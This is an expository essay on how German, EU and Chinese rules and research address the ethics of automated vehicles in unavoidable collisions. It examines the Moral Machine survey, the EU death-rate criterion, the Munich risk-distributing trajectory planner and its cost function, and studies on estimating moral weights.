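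Rule 8 also gives a legal reason for caution. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and engineers can't easily turn that judgement into a general instruction beforehand. The rule therefore states that nobody can program genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question, and suggests that an independent federal office draw lessons from accidents.

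Still, the software will do something when such a case arises, and Rule 9 sets limits on it:

- It must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another, which rules out sacrificing one person to save several.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
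- Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

The ban on offsetting appears to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries, because software that minimises the number of people injured will sometimes steer towards one person to spare five.

The ban comes from constitutional law. A German law had allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to protect people on the ground. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this law because it would reduce innocent passengers to a mere means of saving others. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that the judgment was controversial but thought that lawmakers should follow it.

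The Ethics Commission defends the permission by arguing that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hit. A rule that lowers the risk to every road user equally is therefore in everyone's interest at that point, including that of the person it later harms. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

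This argument from everyone's prior interest has an unintended implication, since it supports exactly the kind of sacrifice that the ban forbids. Suppose that five people will be in a car's path and a sixth will be to the side, and that each is equally likely to be in any of the six places. Each person has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six would prefer a car that swerves.

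The two provisions are consistent if "equally" is read strictly. In a choice between harming one person and harming a group, someone who cycles alone will usually be the one person, and bus passengers will usually be in the group. Software that minimized the number of people harmed would lower the passengers' risk and might raise the cyclist's, so it would fail the Ethics Commission's condition. Programming that makes nobody worse off, such as driving more slowly near crossings or braking earlier, would still be allowed, because it reduces injuries without redirecting harm to someone who was safe. However, this narrow reading leaves the rules with no guidance for cases where redirecting harm would save lives.

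If several people are already in immediate danger and the car cannot spare them all, the members thought it reasonable to require the fewest deaths possible, but they reached no consensus and recommended further study. Even this exception is hard to reconcile with the 2006 judgment, since the passengers of a hijacked airliner are also already in mortal danger.

The position of the occupants is also unsettled. The Ethics Commission would not oblige them to give up their lives for others, yet Rule 9 protects "non-involved" people, a term the rules don't define. A child on the pavement surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether an adult crossing the street does, because pedestrians are part of traffic too.

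The Ethics Commission holds that every killing by an automated vehicle is wrong, but that the manufacturer is not necessarily liable for it. The report compares such a killing to a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk.

### What the Moral Machine's visitors preferred

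While the Ethics Commission was working, a group led by Iyad Rahwan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was asking the public about similar dilemmas through a website called the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016. In each scenario, a driverless car was about to kill someone, and the visitor chose between two outcomes, typically staying on course or swerving.

Each session had 13 scenarios, one of them completely random. The other 12 were drawn from about 26 million possibilities, with two scenarios for each of six traits: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The researchers also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare someone. By 2018 the site had collected some 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

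Worldwide, people preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The Ethics Commission agreed about sparing humans over pets, prohibited favoring the young, and was divided on or opposed to favoring larger groups.

A decent argument for following public opinion is that these cars will share the streets with everyone, and people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose choices they find repugnant. The preference for the young also rests on more than prejudice. A child has more life to lose, and since everyone is young at some point, a rule that favours the young might treat people equally over their whole lives.

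According to the argument from equal dignity, lives should not be ranked at all. The German constitution guarantees human dignity and the right to life to each person, so a 70-year-old has the same rights as a child. A majority cannot vote these rights away, even in a survey with millions of responses. This protection matters because survey participants from countries with greater economic inequality showed a much stronger preference for saving people of higher social status. A manufacturer that followed local opinion on age would need a reason from outside the survey not to follow it on wealth.

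There are also practical objections to following these preferences. They differ by region, with a weaker preference for sparing the young in a group of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries, so a car that followed them might have to change its priorities at a border. The participants were volunteers who had to choose between two outcomes and could not answer that both lives counted the same. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people's answers change under time pressure and when they have more options.

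The dignity argument seems decisive on social status but less so on age, because the Ethics Commission's own reasoning about vaccination could support an age rule. Under such a rule, everyone who lived a full lifetime would get extra protection when young and less when old. The Commission's condition of equal benefit rules this out, since people who were already old when the rule took effect would only lose by it. It is debatable whether this transitional unfairness should settle the question. But software would also have to judge ages correctly within fractions of a second, and Uber's software could not even determine whether it had detected a person.

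### The Act of 2021

The federal government sent its bill to parliament in March 2021, and the resulting Act took effect that July. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) cites the Ethics Commission and names Rule 7 in its explanatory reasons. These also explain that the clauses are general because a list of specific dilemmas would always have gaps, which made an abstract rule seem better suited to setting limits for programmers.

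The clauses are now part of Germany's road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Under section 1e, a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, with human life having the highest priority.
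3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The government's reasons for the Act list age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, but the Act itself gives no examples. It also has no clause on offsetting victims against one another.

A neighbouring provision applies the same priorities to the technical supervisor's orders. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, whether in traffic or not, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely.

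The Act also puts Rule 5 into practice by limiting where a vehicle may operate. The competent authority, usually that of the federal state, must approve the operating area. The federal government expects, for instance, that areas with unguarded level crossings may be unsuitable for a vehicle that can't handle them. Restricting where a vehicle drives is less ambitious than programming its choices in a crisis, but much easier to verify.

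The Act relies heavily on the manufacturer for evidence. The manufacturer must assess the risks and make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets all the technical conditions. The vehicle's keeper must store data from accidents and near misses. The authority can demand these data, and people with a legal claim after a crash can request the data they need to pursue it.

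A declaration is weak evidence for the third condition, especially when the software has learned its behaviour from examples. Preventing the software from recognising children would be a bad way to comply, because children are more likely to run into the road and a safe car should slow down for them. A better check might be to simulate an unavoidable collision twice, swapping a child and an adult of similar size and movement, and see whether the car changes course. The Act doesn't specify any such test.

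The clauses have had little use so far. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) reported in September that most German projects were still pilots. A commercial service needs approval for the vehicle, approval for the area, registration, and a passenger transport licence. Waymo had just announced test drives in Munich and planned to open a public service around the end of 2027.

### How the wording reached European law

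In August 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* set common EU rules for approving driverless vehicles. It originally covered carrying people or goods within a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Three of the performance requirements in Annex II deal with whom the vehicle protects.

Point 2.1.1.1 applies when the system cannot avoid choosing between risks to human life. Like the German Act, it forbids any weighting by personal characteristics. Point 2.1.1.2 prohibits the system from prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over the lives of those outside. It goes further than the Ethics Commission here, since a manufacturer cannot sell a car that protects its passengers at everyone else's expense. However, it does not forbid prioritizing people outside the vehicle over its passengers.

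Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or softening collisions "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account. This is weaker than the "shall" used in the two points before it. The point is also in slight tension with the ban on using personal characteristics, because a frail 80-year-old is more vulnerable than a healthy adult, but frailty is part of a person's physical constitution. The conflict disappears if vulnerability means having no vehicle body for protection. Software could then give a cyclist more room than a lorry without using the cyclist's personal characteristics.

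| Subject | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human driving | Harm must fall | None among the technical conditions in section 1e | Overall risk must not rise |
| Life and property | Life first | Life first | Life first |
| Personal features | Banned, with examples | Banned, no examples | Banned, no examples |
| Offsetting victims | Banned | No clause | No clause |
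| Reducing injuries | General programming may be justifiable | Design must aim to avoid and reduce harm | System must avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks |
| People outside the vehicle | No sacrifice of the uninvolved | No ranking against occupants | Not subordinate to occupants |

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This European test is slightly more lenient than Germany's requirement of a positive risk balance, because it would allow a system exactly as dangerous as human driving. Since it considers only overall risk, it would also allow the earlier example of a system that makes occupants safer but endangers pedestrians, unless point 2.1.1.2 prohibits it.

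Annex III contains far more concrete requirements. At speeds up to 60 km/h in urban and rural driving, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An inspector can test these duties on a track with a dummy, but could hardly test the ban on weighting lives that way. Uber's car was going faster than 60 km/h in Tempe, so these requirements would not have covered the crash, although the general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions would have.

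### One death in ten million hours

Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines how much remaining risk is acceptable and must consider accident data where available, the state of technology, and the performance of competent and careful human drivers. UN Regulation No. 185 uses a similar human-driver benchmark. A footnote in the first regulation gives a suggested figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

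For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, the calculation is:

3,000 × 10 × 365 = 10.95 million hours a year

10.95 million × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 deaths a year

So a fleet of this size that exactly met the criterion would kill about one person a year on average. Assuming an average speed of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million kilometres.

It is hard to verify that a fleet meets this limit. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly at the limit has about a one in three chance of having no deaths in a year. A fleet twice as dangerous still has a chance of about 11 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet meets the limit would take roughly 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about two years and nine months. By then the manufacturer would probably have changed the software several times. A regulator therefore also has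 to look at injuries, near misses and simulations, which is presumably why the regulation requires reporting after approval.

The criterion is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. The European Commission based the criterion on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The footnote combines all deaths and does not separate those of passengers from those of people outside the vehicle.

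### What changed in March 2026

The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. It amended several definitions and parts of Annex III, and added an Annex V on valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so the points on human life and the suggested limit of one death in ten million hours still apply.

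The larger change is that the 2026 amendment prepares to lift the EU's cap on driverless vehicles, starting with valet parking. Since 2022, a small-series scheme had limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. At that rate, a single type of robotaxi would need two years to reach the 3,000 cars in the calculation above.

In return, Annex V limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. The general rules allow a vehicle to reduce the severity of a collision when it can no longer avoid it. In a car park, the manufacturer can choose a speed low enough for the car to stop in time, so the car should hardly ever have to choose whom to hit. This is close to what the Ethics Commission wanted from Rule 5, though it is much harder to achieve on a city street at normal traffic speeds.

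### Gaps in the Act

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) examines what the lawmakers left open. One of the critics, Christoph Lütge, had helped write the original rules as a member of the Ethics Commission. The three regard the Act as a cautious first step that covers vehicles in limited areas, and they think parliament will have to amend it before private cars can drive themselves widely.

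Kriebitz and colleagues' main complaint is that the Act does not define "personal characteristics". Age and sex clearly count because the government's reasons mention them. It is less clear whether a car that must hit either someone crossing illegally or someone crossing legally may prefer to hit the person breaking the law. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity or age, but the Act does not settle the point. Many visitors to the Moral Machine would have spared the law-abiding pedestrian, although participants from poorer countries were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

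There is still good reason to treat rule-breakers equally. Whether people cross illegally depends partly on where the authorities put crossings and how they design the road, as with the brick path in Tempe. Software that gave less protection to people who cross illegally would put more risk on those who live beside badly designed roads. It would also expose them to a greater risk of death for an offence normally punished with a small fine.

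The other gap in the Act is whether a vehicle may take the number of victims into account. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows the Ethics Commission and the Constitutional Court in refusing to offset lives, but they want a clear statement. Their request is reasonable, because the text can also support the opposite view. It requires designers to reduce harm, and the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of any of them. One manufacturer could read the Act as permitting vehicles to compare numbers of victims and another as prohibiting it, and both could sign the declaration in good faith.

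Kriebitz and colleagues argue that companies should not decide this, because they lack the moral legitimacy to do so when ethics gives no clear answer. They add that such cases are not yet urgent while vehicles are few and confined to restricted areas. That was reasonable in 2022, but it will become less so as fleets grow. The EU regulation repeats the undefined term and does not address numbers either, so the same uncertainty now extends well beyond Germany.

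### The European experts and the Chinese guidelines

In 2020, after the German rules but before the EU regulation, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, an expert group of the European Commission, published *20 Recommendations* on connected and automated vehicles. Jean-François Bonnefon had also helped to devise the Moral Machine. The first recommendation, like Rule 2, is that the vehicles must reduce physical harm to people. But it adds much of what the German principle lacked: an objective baseline, consistent measures for comparing the vehicles fairly with others, and new methods of monitoring safety continuously.

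The EU regulation adopted monitoring but only part of the baseline idea, since each manufacturer still defines its own acceptance criteria. That makes it harder for the public to compare two companies, even if an approval authority has checked both. The second recommendation is to prevent unsafe use through inherently safe design centred on the user's perspective. For Uber's test cars, this would have meant designing the operator's job around how well people can sustain attention.

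In July 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its own ethical guidelines for driving automation, which apply to developers, manufacturers and users. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the responsible ethics subcommittee, as saying that such systems have "both technical and social attributes". Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, reported that the guidelines prioritize the lives of people both inside and outside the vehicle.

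The guidelines call for reducing harm to humans as far as possible in an unavoidable accident. Taken literally, this would favour saving the larger group, but the Ethics Commission refused to allow that as a general rule. Fairness and avoiding bias are also among the guidelines' basic principles, but the published accounts mention no specific ban on choosing between victims by age or sex.

The guidelines differ most from the German approach on responsibility. According to Wang, the human driver is responsible up to level 2, and at levels 3 and 4 it depends on the situation. At level 5 the automated system itself is generally the main responsible entity. Software cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a victim's family, so this rule alone could easily have left nobody to answer for a crash. The guidelines therefore add, as 刘 reported in *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布* for the newspaper *Science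 and Technology Daily*, that whenever the system counts as responsible, accountability must be clearly traceable to a person or a legal entity such as a company. Germany reaches a similar result by giving the duties directly to the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor.

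## A driving algorithm that shares out risk

Germany's Act and the EU regulation restrict how a vehicle may rank people's lives, but neither provides a way to measure how it divides risk among them. Every vehicle divides risk, even in ordinary traffic. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room by moving towards the oncoming lane, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to the car's passengers and anyone coming the other way. A vehicle's risk distribution is how its choices divide the chance and severity of injury among people. Human drivers determine it intuitively, but in an automated vehicle it depends on the planner, the part of the software that chooses the path.

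In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to make this division explicit and fair. All three work at the Technical University of Munich, two in automotive technology and one in an institute for AI ethics. They released their code as open source.

### How the planner works

The planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is driving:

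1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a cap on risk, and keeps only the best level that contains any paths.
3. It calculates a cost for each remaining path.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

Risk here means probability multiplied by harm:

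R = p × H

The probability of a collision, p, comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The network gives a most likely path and a spread of uncertainty around it, and the planner compares these with the positions the car would occupy. The harm, H, runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury. It depends mainly on Δv, the change in a person's speed in the collision:

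Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

A and B are the two colliding parties, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area come from American crash records, and c_area reflects where the impact falls. One set of coefficients applies to vehicle occupants and another to unprotected people such as cyclists.

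Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg including the bicycle. The formula gives a Δv of about 17 km/h for the cyclist and 1 km/h for the car, so it accounts for the cyclist's greater vulnerability through the difference in mass. The model leaves out age, sex and other personal features, which German law forbids a vehicle to take into account. It also leaves out damage to property.

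The planner sets each person's risk for the whole path to the highest value of p × H at any moment along it. This avoids counting the same possible collision many times. It also means driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds scores no worse than doing so for one second.

A car that accepted no risk could never move, so the planner needs a cap on risk, R_max. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, the car stays behind, even if its passengers will be late. The car may exceed the cap only when it has no valid alternative. Authorities already set such limits indirectly when they choose urban speed limits, because they accept some danger in exchange for mobility.

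### What makes a path expensive

For valid paths, the cost adds up risk, discomfort and lost time. When no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and time and looks only at risk. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. For n road users, including the car's occupants, the four terms are as follows.

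| Term | Formula | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | Keep overall risk low |
| J_E, equality | Sum of all differences \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\|, divided by the number of pairs | Keep people's risks similar |
| J_M, the worst-off | (highest Hᵢ)^γ | Keep the worst possible injury mild |
| J_R, responsibility | (r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ) / n | Discount the risk of those who cause danger |

The preprint omits the division by n in the last formula, but the accompanying text requires it. Without it, a car in a scene with three road users could lower its cost by increasing the risk to anyone whose r was above one third.

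The responsibility share, r, is 0 for someone who did nothing to create the danger, and always stays below 1 so that nobody's risk disappears. Geisslinger and colleagues give three reasons for raising it. The person may have broken a traffic rule, which the software checks by calculating the area each road user could legally reach. They may be in a heavy vehicle, which brings more danger into traffic however well they drive. Or they may have had more room to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

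Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the first reason for discounting risk will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. But it would also have discounted the risk to Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The researchers admit that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs from someone fleeing a pursuer, and that software has too little information to judge such cases fully.

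### A choice between two paths

Suppose a car can take either of two paths, and the choice affects its occupant, a cyclist and a second driver. The numbers in this example are invented and far higher than in real traffic.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Second driver's risk | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total risk | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.030 | 0.037 |
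| Average difference (J_E) | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Path A has the lower total. Path B is more equal and better for the worst-off person, the cyclist. If the worst-off term simply used the highest individual risk, the car would choose A only when

w_B > 4·w_E + 3·w_M

So if equality and the worst-off had the same weight, total risk would need more than seven times that weight for the algorithm to choose path A. If the cyclist had run a red light and had an r of 0.5, a little under five times that weight would be enough. A cap of 0.05 would exclude path A before any weighing.

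The planner's actual worst-off term uses harm without probability, so path B improves the term if the car passes more slowly, because a collision would then hurt the cyclist less. If the car keeps its speed but leaves more room, only the probability of a collision falls and the term stays the same. Harm is usually a much larger number than risk, which is why the formula includes the exponent γ. A harm of 0.6 shrinks to 0.36 when γ is 2 and to 0.08 when γ is 5, so γ acts as another weight.

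A more serious problem with the equality term is that it improves when the safest people are made less safe, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose all three people had a risk of 0.06 on a hypothetical path C. Two of them would be less safe than on path A, and nobody would be safer. Yet with equal weights, and the highest risk used in place of the worst-off term, path C scores 0.120 and path A scores 0.123. The car prefers lower scores, so it would choose C over A.

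Judging by the formulas, making w_B more than twice w_E would fix this, because raising anyone's risk would then always raise the cost, however many people are involved. Discounts for responsibility push the required ratio higher. The published simulations gave all the principles equal weight, which doesn't meet this condition.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of test situations for driving software. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The "ethical" planner used the cost function above. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The simulated road users could not react to the car, so the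 researchers left out the responsibility term.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The automated car's occupants faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical one. Compared with the selfish planner, it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the risk to the car's occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because collisions injure them more.

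The researchers also added up the injuries in the simulated collisions. These mostly matched the estimated risks, but the harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions. That is plausible, but the planner's own risk estimates still support its main benefit better than the simulated injuries do.

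### The numbers that engineers still need

The planner has no recommended weights or recommended cap. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) lists the value-laden terms that someone has to specify before a manufacturer could use such a method. The list applies to a revised, five-step version for hazardous situations, and the paper gives figures only as illustrations.

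| Term | What someone must decide | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | How much risk to any person switches the car into hazard mode, in which only safety counts | More than 0.2 |
| Probability threshold | The highest acceptable chance of a collision when the harm would exceed 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Harm threshold | The highest acceptable harm when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.8 | 0.7 |
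| Types of road user | Who counts as vulnerable, and how much their risk counts | Pedestrian 1.0, cyclist 0.8, motor vehicle 0.5 |
| Principles of distribution | Which ideas of fairness to include | Total risk and equality |
| Weights | How much each principle counts | 0.5 each |

Even a technical term such as harm requires a choice of measure. Engineers can use the change in speed, the chance of death or a medical injury scale, and these may rank the same two collisions differently.

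Poszler and colleagues apply the method to a car that can hit an oncoming vehicle, a vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. All four options exceed the risk limit for somebody, so the car enters hazard mode. The thresholds then exclude hitting the pedestrian, who would face an 80 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9. After halving the risks to people in vehicles and applying the weights, the method gives scores of 0.38 for the oncoming vehicle, 0.49 for the vehicle in front and 0.58 for the wall. The car steers into the oncoming vehicle because that option has the lowest score.

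This outcome depends heavily on the choice of principles. The oncoming driver takes on a risk of 0.24, whereas hitting the wall would leave nearly all the risk with the car's occupant. The method has no term for whether the oncoming driver is one of the uninvolved people whom Germany's Ethics Commission wanted to protect.

Real thresholds would have to be far smaller. The EU's suggested limit of one death in ten million hours covers all the risk in an hour of driving, while the planner's cap applies to a single path. If a car overtook ten cyclists an hour and did nothing else dangerous, each manoeuvre could carry at most a one in 100 million chance of a death. To set the cap, engineers therefore need to know how often risky situations occur on the roads where the car will drive.

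### Judging the driver, the deed and the outcome

The Munich planner's cost function has no term for whether the car obeys traffic law or drives considerately. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which includes both, holds that people judge an action by combining quick evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, 2020) suggested building the model into vehicles. *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević) then translated its three parts into driving style, compliance with traffic rules and risk distribution, each with its own ethical settings. Of these, the Munich planner covers only risk distribution.

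The evidence for the model comes from surveys about human drivers. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, gave 274 philosophers short stories about everyday trips. In one, a caring or abusive parent drives a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. All three parts of the model affected how acceptable the philosophers found the driver's conduct. Obeying the rule had the largest effect, 2.73 points on a ten-point scale.

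*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 457 ethicists, that produced a different order. The driver's character had the largest effect, at 2.39 points, followed by the outcome, at 1.05. Obeying the rules made almost no difference overall because two opposite effects cancelled out. Ethicists who watched a video rated rule-following 1.66 points higher than rule-breaking, while those who read the same story rated it 1.37 points lower. Among 146 students who watched scenes on a 360-degree screen, character, outcome and rule-following all had the expected effect, and character again had the largest.

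These results support the claim that people care about more than outcomes. Ethicists who preferred different moral theories also judged the trips in much the same way, which is encouraging for anyone who wants shared rules. But engineers could not use these studies to set a weight for rule-following, because its effect was positive or negative depending on whether people read about the trips or watched them. Character may also have seemed important because of the stories used, since an abusive parent is a very strong cue. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that smooth braking and courtesy at junctions could play a similar role for automated cars, but their participants did not judge any such cars.

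Another difficulty is that people judged the stories knowing how they ended, whereas a planner has to act on risks. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that people may condemn an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk. A car trained on such judgements would therefore learn partly from hindsight.

### Estimating the weights from people's choices

Researchers could instead ask people to make trade-offs and calculate the weights from their answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) did this with 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. An ethical goal function is a formula that scores each possible action by its morally relevant features, so that the vehicle can choose the highest-scoring one.

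Each participant saw 24 written scenarios and chose between two actions by the car or no action at all. The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental harm. The model first prefers any option that avoids serious injury. If both options are equally grave in this respect, it adds up the weights of each option's features to give a utility, U. The chance that people choose option A is then

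P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(N))

where B is the other action and N is doing nothing.

In the life-threatening scenarios, a severe injury had a weight of 0.45 and a death had a weight of −0.70. These weights imply that people would choose the severe injury over the death about 76 per cent of the time if doing nothing were not an option and everything else were equal. A severe traffic violation, such as running a red light, had a weight of −1.87. A car that followed the function literally would let someone die rather than run a red light, even if running it would reduce the death to a severe injury. Participants can hardly have meant this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count and only 13 per cent said the same of legality.

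Many of these weights were strongly correlated, which makes individual values unreliable, and Gros and colleagues simplified the model before testing it. The simpler version predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants' agreement with one another was limited, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study shows that researchers can estimate such a function, but not that this one is suitable for use in a car. The function also gave extra weight to younger victims, which the German Act would not allow. Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step and propose to keep revising it with feedback from society.

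### Practical wisdom at the wheel

Gibea and Uszkai's *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* starts from virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. Gibea and Uszkai want a car to behave as a wise local driver would, though they don't think it can be wise itself, because it cannot deliberate or act for moral reasons. Companies would select and label examples of good driving in each city and train the software on them.

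Gibea and Uszkai describe a junction in Bucharest where drivers regularly cross a painted traffic island to reach their lane early. This frees another lane and, they say, endangers nobody. A car that strictly followed the markings would add to the queue. Adjusting the weights on risk or equality would not settle this case, because the difficulty is understanding a local custom.

But the example also shows why the proposal is hard to turn into a requirement. A manufacturer would have to train its cars to break a traffic rule deliberately, and a regulator would need a way to tell sensible exceptions from common bad habits. Gibea and Uszkai recognise that it is dangerous to copy behaviour just because it is common, and they would involve pedestrians and cyclists in the selection. They have not yet built or tested such a system. At another Bucharest junction, where drivers disagreed about who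 could merge first, the city eventually put up a barrier. Repainting the island might likewise be easier than teaching every car the custom.

### Are the estimates good enough?

Critics can object that the planner's precise formulas rest on guesses. The published version accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go. It leaves out errors in detecting them or in controlling the car, so it calculates no risk for a person the sensors miss. In Tempe, a risk planner using the predictions of Uber's software would have given Herzberg a risk close to zero for most of the car's approach, and no choice of weights could have corrected that. Poszler and colleagues add that some detection systems recognise people with darker skin less reliably.

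The usual reply is that every driving system relies on such estimates. Even a rule to leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist depends on an assumption about how cyclists move, and engineers can at least check an explicit estimate against what happens on the road. This is a good reply for most driving, where slowing down makes everyone safer and the exact numbers hardly matter. It is weaker when making one person safer puts another at greater risk. In the example above, path B would have the lower total risk if the cyclist's true risk on it were less than half the estimate.

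Better prediction would help more here than more refined ethical rules. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the Munich risk model and combines it with a neural network designed to retain information about earlier movements. Uber's software kept discarding that information. But more elaborate calculations take longer. Poszler and colleagues mention about two milliseconds per path, so a computer that checked 500 paths one after another would need about a second.

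### Who chooses the weights?

The weights also have political consequences that few people would notice. Doubling w_E can shift risk from cyclists to drivers, or the reverse, without any public decision. Geisslinger and colleagues want the values to come from a consensus of all road users, but they also consider letting individuals choose. Individual choice would be a mistake if it let owners prioritise their own safety, because other road users would bear the added risk. In the EU, the ban on ranking occupants' lives above others' should already prevent this.

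A car distributes risk even if its algorithm has no explicit weights. Poszler and colleagues cite a 2014 Google patent for positioning a car within its lane to reduce the risk to its passengers, without considering the people outside. The methods in later Google patents also accounted for pedestrians. The argument for explicit weights is that the public can debate them, provided the company discloses them.

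Disclosure alone would not be enough, because few people would guess from a list of equal weights that the car might prefer a path that is worse for two people and better for nobody. A regulator would learn more by asking how the car behaves in a set of standard situations. The regulator could also borrow an idea from radiation protection, where philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that limits on each person's dose take priority over the total dose. For cars, this would mean fixing the cap first, so that no choice of weights could justify exposing one cyclist to an extreme risk when a safer path was available.

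### Driving without an explicit cost

Some developers train a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, often by imitating human drivers. Such end-to-end systems may have no cost function to adjust. The way they distribute risk comes from their training examples, including those of drivers who pass cyclists too closely.

Developers could choose the examples more carefully, as Gibea and Uszkai suggest, but this gives only indirect control. They could also put a check between the network and the car's controls, which would estimate the risks of the proposed path and reject the path if they exceeded the cap. The check would need a safe alternative ready, and it would not prevent unfair distributions of risk below the cap.

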